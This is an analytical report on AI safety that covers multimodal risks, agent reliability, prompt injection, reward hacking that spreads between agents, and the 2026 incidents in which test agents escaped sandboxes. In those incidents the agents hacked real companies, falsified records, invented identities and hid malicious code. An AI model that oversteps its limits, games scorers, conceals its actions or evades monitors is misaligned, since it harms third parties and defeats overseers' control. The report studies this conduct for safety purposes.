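Sound also conveys information a transcript leaves out. Suppose a child asks a voice assistant how to use a power drill. The words are harmless, but a sensible adult who heard the voice would suggest finding a grown-up. In *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-Audio answered every such request without taking the child's voice into account, while Gemini 3 Pro took it into account 39.5% of the time. When the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child, the best text model responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases.

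Leading models could usually identify such cues when asked about them directly, so poor audio recognition was not the only problem. They could recognize a child's voice and had the information needed to respond appropriately to a child, but they didn't combine the two, even though Wang and colleagues had reminded them that the voice and the background might matter.

In these tests, only some of a model's text safeguards carried over to speech. When the words themselves were harmful, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. They were much less consistent in protecting secrets such as account numbers and passwords, which Gemini 3 Pro disclosed in 23.9% of the written tests and 77.7% of those in clear speech.

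Combinations of data types are harder still to check. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Neither is worrying alone, but together they may indicate a suicide risk. A filter that checks the words and the picture separately would miss that risk. Zhu and colleagues built a filter that can examine text, images, video and audio and explain its decisions. Developers can run it alongside a model without retraining the model.

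*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge such combinations. It contains 1,196 scenarios, each with an image, a sound clip and a remark, and pairs unsafe scenes with safe ones that differ in only a detail or two. The best models classified about 64.5% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 80.6% of the scenes with a physical danger but only 44.0% of those with a social harm, such as exploitation. It also wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the safe scenes in the legal category.

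The models in MCBench are mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their task was to judge a scene, not to refuse a request. The false alarms are still informative. If a monitor in a care home reports a break-in whenever a resident watches a crime drama, someone will soon unplug it, and it will then miss a real break-in.

### How the leading models compare

In a January safety report on seven leading models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no pattern of worse scores on harmful questions with images than on harmful text, which suggests that images are not always a weak point. The table gives their safety scores for four models, and higher scores are safer. "Under attack" means the testers used known methods for getting round refusals.

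| Model | Text | Text with images | Text, under attack | Text with images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

Under attack, all four models did considerably worse on text alone. This counts against the idea that each new kind of input is automatically the easiest to attack. It doesn't show that images make a model safer, because the two columns come from different requests and different attacks, and the text attacks may have been better. The lowest scores were for producing images. On the standard tests, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 60.0% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 47.9%.

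Text tests can also miss harmful behavior that appears with other types of input. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small model to give racist answers about photographs of faces, then asked it unrelated questions. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, it scored 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text alone. After a lighter version of the training, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a tester using only text would have found almost nothing wrong. The harmful training examples all contained images, which probably explains part of the difference, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own photographs could still miss such damage if it runs only the standard text tests.

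### Harmful outputs

Developers seem to have had more trouble making image generation safe than text generation. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that handle both images and text. GPT-5 produced harmful images for 26.4% of the written requests designed to elicit them, and harmful text for 6.2% of those designed to elicit harmful text. The image and text scenarios differed, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

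A better-controlled comparison keeps the intended image the same and varies how the user asks for it. When the request required GPT-5 to combine several pictures, the share of harmful images rose from 26.4% to 34.8%. The pictures and the instruction could each look harmless on their own. Several weaker open models produced fewer harmful images this way, possibly because they couldn't combine the pictures well enough.

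*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) similarly found that five image generators built on multimodal language models generally produced more unsafe images than two *diffusion models*, an established type that forms a picture by gradually removing noise. The difference was especially clear on prompt sets based on a long template. A generator that follows complicated instructions better will also follow complicated harmful ones better, unless its safeguards improve too.

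Sexual imagery made without consent is perhaps the clearest harm that multimodality adds. A fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl harms her as soon as her classmates see it, whereas bad advice in text usually does damage only if someone acts on it. Making one takes only an ordinary photograph of her and a tool that will alter it. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that users were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs and to make sexualised images of children. A company can block such edits on its own service, but it can do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

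Voice and video fraud works by faking evidence that people used to trust. In February 2024 Hong Kong police described a case in which a finance worker transferred about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. AI makes this old kind of fraud more convincing, but some of the best defences don't involve AI. The worker could have phoned the officer back on a known number, and the firm could have required a second person to approve large transfers through a separate channel.

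A protein designed by AI could have physical effects that no picture has. Biologists already use specialised AI models to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Many medicines work this way, by attaching to a particular protein in the body.

A success rate of, say, 10% would be dreadful for a bill-paying assistant, but it would be useful in a laboratory, which can make many designs and keep the ones that work. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 88% of the time. (Real designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be quite different.)

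A protein that binds to something is not necessarily toxic, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to make the protein, keep it stable and get it into a victim. But a general-purpose model that can do this design work could let someone design such proteins by asking in plain language. A safeguard trained to detect dangerous text may also miss a dangerous protein sequence, for much the same reason that it can miss a dangerous picture. None of the safety comparisons above tests safeguards on protein sequences.

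### Is multimodality a separate source of catastrophic risk?

On present evidence, multimodality mainly adds to the risks from misuse and autonomy. If every model could handle only text and code, criminals could still use AI to break into computers, and an agent with access to a bank's systems could still move money. The most discussed routes to loss of control would also remain open. Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices would disappear, which would spare many people great distress, but those harms fall on one victim or one company at a time.

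Multimodality is especially closely tied to autonomy when it lets models act in new settings. A model that can read a screen can operate software built for people, and one that can interpret a camera feed can direct a robot. In the pointing study, when the five models had to mark a location, they refused an average of only 12.7% of the harmful requests about robots and their surroundings. Such a failure could break someone's hand if a robot arm goes straight to the marked box, but may only waste a few seconds if a warehouse worker looks at the box before anything moves.

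Biology is the most plausible exception. A novice in a laboratory often can't put into words what has gone wrong, but could show it to a camera. Multimodal help might therefore reduce the need for practical experience, a barrier that written advice leaves in place. Protein design could reduce another such barrier, the need for specialist design skills. The harm could be enormous, but there is still little evidence that either barrier has weakened *for a would-be attacker*.

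Multimodality makes testing a much larger job. A text-only model has one kind of input to check, but text, images, audio and video can be combined in 15 ways. If the model can reply with words, pictures or locations, there are 45 pairings of input and output. Lee and colleagues covered seven pairings and called their test the first comprehensive one for such models. Developers might not have to repair all 45 separately, since work by D'Incà and colleagues and by Shayegani and colleagues suggests that some safety training can carry over from one pairing to another, but they would still have to check where it does.

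## What changes when AI systems act on their own

A model that can read a screen or a camera feed does no direct damage until someone lets it act on what it sees. Once it can act, more of its errors take effect before anyone has checked them. Autonomy also brings problems that chatbots rarely have, such as commands hidden in a web page and bad behavior copied from other agents.

### A scale of autonomy

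*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy as one factor in deciding who should have access to an AI system. The table applies these levels to an agent that books train tickets.

| Level | What the system does | The ticket agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to prompts | Suggests trains to Lyon |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, after a person confirms | Looks up a fare when its owner clicks "allow" |
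| 2 | Carries out a plan of several steps, with human checkpoints | Fills the basket and waits for approval to pay |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority over outside actions | Rebooks cancelled trains all year on a saved card |
| 4 | Acquires resources, starts other agents or changes its own deployment | Rents a server and runs ten more agents to watch for cheap fares |

The same model could run at several of these levels. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a mode that skips requests for permission. Turning on this mode could move the agent from level 2 to level 3.

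A model's capability still limits how autonomously it can work, because a model that loses track after ten steps is of little use at level 3. But a developer who tests a model at level 2 can't assume the results will hold for a customer who runs it at level 3.

Stein also looked for evidence that agents are gaining more power to act. He collected 177,436 public tools that developers had created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Agents are also helping to build these tools. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62%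 in February 2026.

The study estimates use from download counts, which cover about a quarter of the tools. A download doesn't show whether an agent ran the tool or whether anyone was supervising it. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Most tools that let agents change things were for medium-stakes jobs such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions were growing fast. The study therefore shows that agents can act on more of the world, but not that people supervise them less.

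### How errors build up

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to close a company's monthly accounts, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then

*chance of success = rⁿ*

where r is the reliability of each step and n is the number of steps. With 99% reliability per step, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

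By the same formula, an agent's chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A small improvement in reliability per step can therefore make much longer tasks practical, so people will probably let agents work unsupervised for longer.

Real steps aren't independent, so the true success rate can be higher or lower. For example, a good agent checks its work. If the 99% agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent's success rate rises from 37% to 90%.

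Errors also tend to cluster. The agent might handle 90% of its clients' accounts perfectly but get one step in ten wrong on the other 10%, because those clients keep their books in two currencies. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it now completes about 90% of the jobs. The rest fail almost every time, so running them again won't help. If the errors were independent, five attempts at a job would produce at least one error-free result about 90% of the time, though someone would still have to identify it.

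An early error can do more damage than a late one. If the agent enters an invoice twice at step 3, it may carry out the next 97 steps perfectly and still pay the supplier twice, misreport the profit and file the wrong tax return. The formula counts this as one failed job, the same as a typing error at step 98.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build agent products at IBM, and 19 of them raised the problem of inaccuracy getting worse as errors compound over many steps. One had set a minimum score of 80% for an IT agent, because below that it would be "actively harming your system".

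### Reliability and accuracy

Someone who relies on an agent needs to know when it will fail as well as how often. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 that simulate airline customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. One of their measures is

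*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that fails five times out of five. Three successes out of five score only 0.04. This may seem an odd way to reward failure, but an airline can plan around an agent that always fails at group refunds by sending those refunds to a person. It can't plan around one that fails at random.

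Models became much more accurate over the period, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many could still fail when someone rephrased a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do the same task.

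The overall score leaves out harm, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that safety lags behind capability. Rabanser and colleagues measured harm separately because an average could hide rare disasters, and on that measure the newest models did clearly better than older ones. In customer service, they broke rules such as checking a customer's identity much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. All of these results come from two sets of tasks, and each set used only one way of turning the models into agents, so other agents could behave quite differently.

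Rabanser and colleagues recommend that people demand more reliability as they grant more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable working unsupervised.

### Actions that people cannot undo

Companies can filter harmful text before anyone reads it, but filtering can't undo a payment that an agent has already sent. Rabanser and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Agents have also broken into real outside systems during tests.

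The precautions around an agent partly determine how permanent its damage is. Losing a database could ruin a firm that has no backups, but a well-prepared firm might restore it in an afternoon. A bank can hold large transfers for a day. Such precautions work even if nobody understands why the agent misbehaved. But they can't make leaked information private again, such as the hundreds of thousands of patient records that Stein says agents exposed by mistake.

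### Hidden instructions

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides commands in material that an agent will read. Suppose an agent sorts job applications for a company, and one applicant's CV contains a line, in white text on a white page, telling the agent to email all the other CVs to an outside address. The agent receives both its employer's instructions and the CV as text, so it may follow the hidden command as well as the instructions.

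*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, fell for such attacks in 24–47% of cases. That figure is too old to describe current models, but attacks now happen outside the laboratory too. According to Stein, criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

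The attack works only if the agent reads untrusted material and can do something harmful. The owner can often remove one of these conditions. An agent that sorts CVs, for instance, doesn't need to send email. A general-purpose assistant is harder to protect this way, because people want it to read many kinds of material and do many kinds of tasks.

### Thinner supervision

A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step of a 100-step task would need 50 minutes, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. People tend to approve a plan at the start and look at the result at the end, so they may miss what happens in between.

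An agent can also lose its safety instructions during a long task, even without an attacker. When the agent's working memory fills up, the software may replace the earlier contents with a summary. Li and colleagues describe incidents in which this removed safety instructions, such as one to confirm before acting, and the agent then did something destructive.

Agents might make up for some of the missing supervision by noticing harm themselves. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OASIS, a benchmark of 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. Eight models carried out the tasks with 53 simulated tools. The researchers varied the number of steps and how well each request hid its purpose. For example, an agent that refuses to look for sellers of bomb-making materials might look for them when the search is one step in an "agricultural chemistry" project.

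The agents refused a request less often when its purpose was better hidden. Adding steps to a task had no consistent effect on refusals. Some agents seemed safer on the hardest tasks, but only because they couldn't plan the tasks and gave up.

Agents also refused less often when they had to choose their own tools. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 70% of the harmful tasks when the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, but 27% when it had to choose the tools itself. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 91% to 78%. The models had put the probability that the harmful tasks might do harm above 99% when the researchers asked them beforehand, so they didn't lack the relevant knowledge.

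About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, whereas most other models rarely stopped once they had started. On average, GPT-5 carried out 14% of the harmful steps in a task, compared with 69% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous agent combines high capability with brittle safeguards, because it can complete the harmful plans that it fails to refuse. This is plausible, but their measurements don't quite establish it. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, refused even fewer tasks and carried out 79% of the harmful steps. It is less dangerous only if its plans would fail in the real world, which a simulation with prepared answers can't test. The comparison between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, which are similarly capable, is more informative. When choosing its own tools, the Instruct version refused 74% of the harmful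 tasks and none of the harmless ones, so the Thinking version's poor result was not an unavoidable consequence of capability.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so one agent's reward hacking can become an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

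Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that received neither this sentence nor any earlier work to look at. The sentence was true, and a manager might easily include it in instructions.

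Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A rejected cheat may have shown them a method that worked on the test. Warnings from an honest agent were more effective when they came early. When the warning came before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

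Vaid then planted one persistent cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In networks without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks with warnings, it ended at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

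The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, agents faced a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on what is still in an agent's working memory, so clearing it may be a simple partial remedy.

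Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so copying is clearly avoidable. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. About four-fifths of the agents in his own experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, and none of them could pass the faulty test honestly, a situation that is probably uncommon in real work. But an agent that behaves well alone can behave badly in a group, and a developer who tests agents one at a time would miss this.

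### Do agent safety benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and ran 12 models on four of them. They used Kendall's W to measure how closely the four rankings agreed. It is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order, and would average about 0.25 if the four orders were random. The result was 0.10, so there was no sign that a model that did well on one benchmark would do well on another.

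The benchmarks may still be sound. They covered different dangers, including harmful requests, hidden instructions and agents that break rules to reach a target, and a model might handle one well and another badly. With only four benchmarks, the researchers could also have missed modest agreement between them. Even so, "model A is safer than model B" means little unless the speaker names the danger, and a company can truthfully quote whichever benchmark its product scores best on.

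Li and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on outside threats, such as malicious users, and pay less attention to what an agent might do for reasons of its own. This gap matters because much of the concern about loss of control is about such behavior.

### The argument that agency is the dangerous ingredient

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence becomes dangerous when developers combine it with agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. Yoshua Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which does not take a side on this question.

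1. Developers can't specify a goal precisely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching it. Even if they could, training might produce a slightly different goal.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, and to hide its aims while people can still stop it.
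4. If it becomes more capable than the people in charge of it, they may lose control permanently.

A system would lack the reason in step 3 if it had no goals, and the means if it couldn't act. Bengio and colleagues compare a system that can't act to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't affect the world.

They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. It could help human researchers. It could also check other agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. The acceptable chance of harm would have to be very low, because small risks add up when an agent takes thousands of actions.

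Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next, doing what it says, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could automate this. The design might prevent an accidental loss of control, but it wouldn't stop someone from building an agent on purpose, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do so.

Critics can also question step 3, which assumes that an agent pursues its goal steadily over a long time. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer. Such errors look more like industrial accidents than a plan to escape. But developers are trying to make agents pursue goals more steadily, because customers have little use for an agent that drops its task partway through. If they succeed, this objection will weaken.

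### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. They reviewed research and commercial products and judged how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. They expected both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control.

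"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" recommends that nobody build fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. It supports agents that leave people with some control. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

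This argument lists risks and benefits but does not measure them. An agent could create a new risk and still prevent more harm than it causes, as the bill-paying assistant did in the discussion of expected harm. Human control can also add little protection, for example when a tired employee approves every request.

The definition is also awkward. Programming agents write and run code every day, so whether they meet it depends largely on what counts as a limit set in advance. A programming agent on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than an agent that can't write code but can make bank transfers. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies were holding back from agents that could make purchases by themselves. A year later, Stein found public tools that let agents execute trades and send cryptocurrency.

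Many developers already reduce autonomy to make agents safer. Lee and colleagues found that IBM's developers relied on measures such as human approval and restricted access, which often made the products less useful. One developer complained that an agent could break the rules in its instructions, so that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their measures worked. They prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance or customer adoption, and were more hesitant about measures that reduced its value or delayed its release. They all worked for one company, but other companies presumably face the same commercial pressure.

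### The example of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of both arguments because they act on their own and their mistakes can kill. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence against the idea that handing over control always increases the risk to people. It is less of a problem for Bengio and colleagues, who suggest making agents safer by limiting their knowledge, their range of actions and how far ahead they plan. Waymo's system is narrow in what it can do, since it is built almost entirely for driving. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the cars don't write their own code and so aren't fully autonomous by the paper's definition. That would defend their recommendation, but not their broader claim that risk rises with each step up in autonomy.

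Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues more convincingly that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is extremely capable at one game and easy to control. A self-driving car, however skilled, can't empty a bank account, but a general-purpose agent with the same autonomy might be able to.

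Despite the crash figures, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026. A good average record doesn't rule out failures in unusual situations, and when many cars run similar software, several can make the same mistake.

But people still controlled Waymo's fleet. The state could restrict where the cars drove, and the company could withdraw them or change their software. Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers, because both do the same job and crashes leave records. Nobody has a comparable record for an agent that does a company's accounts and also negotiates its contracts. An agent that can do many kinds of work is therefore harder to assess, and it also has more ways to do harm.

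Generality, capability and autonomy may also be difficult to keep apart. Aguirre acknowledges in *Keep the Future Human* that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Getting a driverless car to break into a bank's computers would mean building a different machine, but getting a capable chatbot to try might only take connecting it to a few tools and turning off its requests for permission.

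## The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to disclose that their agents had broken into real companies' computers during tests. Nobody had directed the agents to attack those companies. The break-ins are the best evidence so far on how well capable agents can be contained, but people disagree about what the incidents show.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

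Developers test a model's hacking skills to learn which safeguards it needs. In ExploitGym, the test involved in this case, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag. The agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended these agents to work alone and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started in training, when an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service on 12 May. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. Agents went on to use the service as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board, and tests resumed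 on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had set up a new board. Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of these were impossible because the specified flaw could not yield the flag, and the test's creators had not realised this.

The agents soon worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, which would have been enough to earn full marks. However, they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent days trying to find ways to fool the check they expected, and looked for clues in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

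The agents broke in on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other systems. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents also gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert on 19 July led the company to these agents. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

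### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth on 9 September. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

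- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
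- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute differs from these because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model then tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to the institute's account, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the model invented several identities to win a real maintainer's approval. When someone challenged the code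 in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

### What the investigators found

The most detailed outside account of the OpenAI case is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% joined.

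Many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But investigators found no agent that alerted OpenAI and only a handful that considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

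At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified output, though Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious attempts. In the cases they examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Falsified records could still mislead people who rely on them to investigate an incident.

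OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Because there was far too much material to read, the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since the investigators could check them against the board, but the findings about what agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

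In July, Anthropic treated its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a series of experiments. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to judge the systems real.

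Anthropic concluded that its models had shown *biased reasoning*, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, by pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents in its four incidents. It has an interest in how people see its models, but this account is much less flattering than its first one. It has also published the Mythos 5 record and engaged METR to investigate independently.

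On 21 September, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published a brief on the OpenAI case, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected security, but it is more concerned that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

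The panel drew on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so its brief reassesses largely the same evidence. The panel says on the page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also does not treat that uncertainty as a reason to expect that people will stay in control.

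### A failure of alignment?

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents become more capable. The claim that they were alignment failures has strong support. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a mistake, but in this case investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

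OpenAI also found a plausible cause in a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI had been teaching models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the habit spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

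The British case is also hard to explain as a security lapse, since the institute had chosen to provide internet access and the model didn't need a security failure to invent a false identity.

The evidence that the problem will grow with capability is weaker, because stronger agents don't necessarily misbehave more often. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training may explain some of the improvement.

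Even 30% would be alarming if it carried over to real systems. It might not, because the newer models attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The result could mean that the models are safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

### A failure of security?

Security specialists tend to blame the companies. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case a containment story and argues that 30-year-old security principles still determine the outcome. In *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, Sancho (2026) likewise wants companies to focus on what an agent can reach and what permissions it has.

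OpenAI's own findings largely support them. The company already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

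By a crude calculation, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. The true reduction could be larger or smaller, because the agents influenced one another. The seven might never have found each other, or one of them might have posted a method that hundreds copied, much as agents copied a teammate's cheating in Vaid's experiments.

Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But good isolation may be harder than "basic security" suggests. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

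Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic's monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, so one monitor can catch what another misses.

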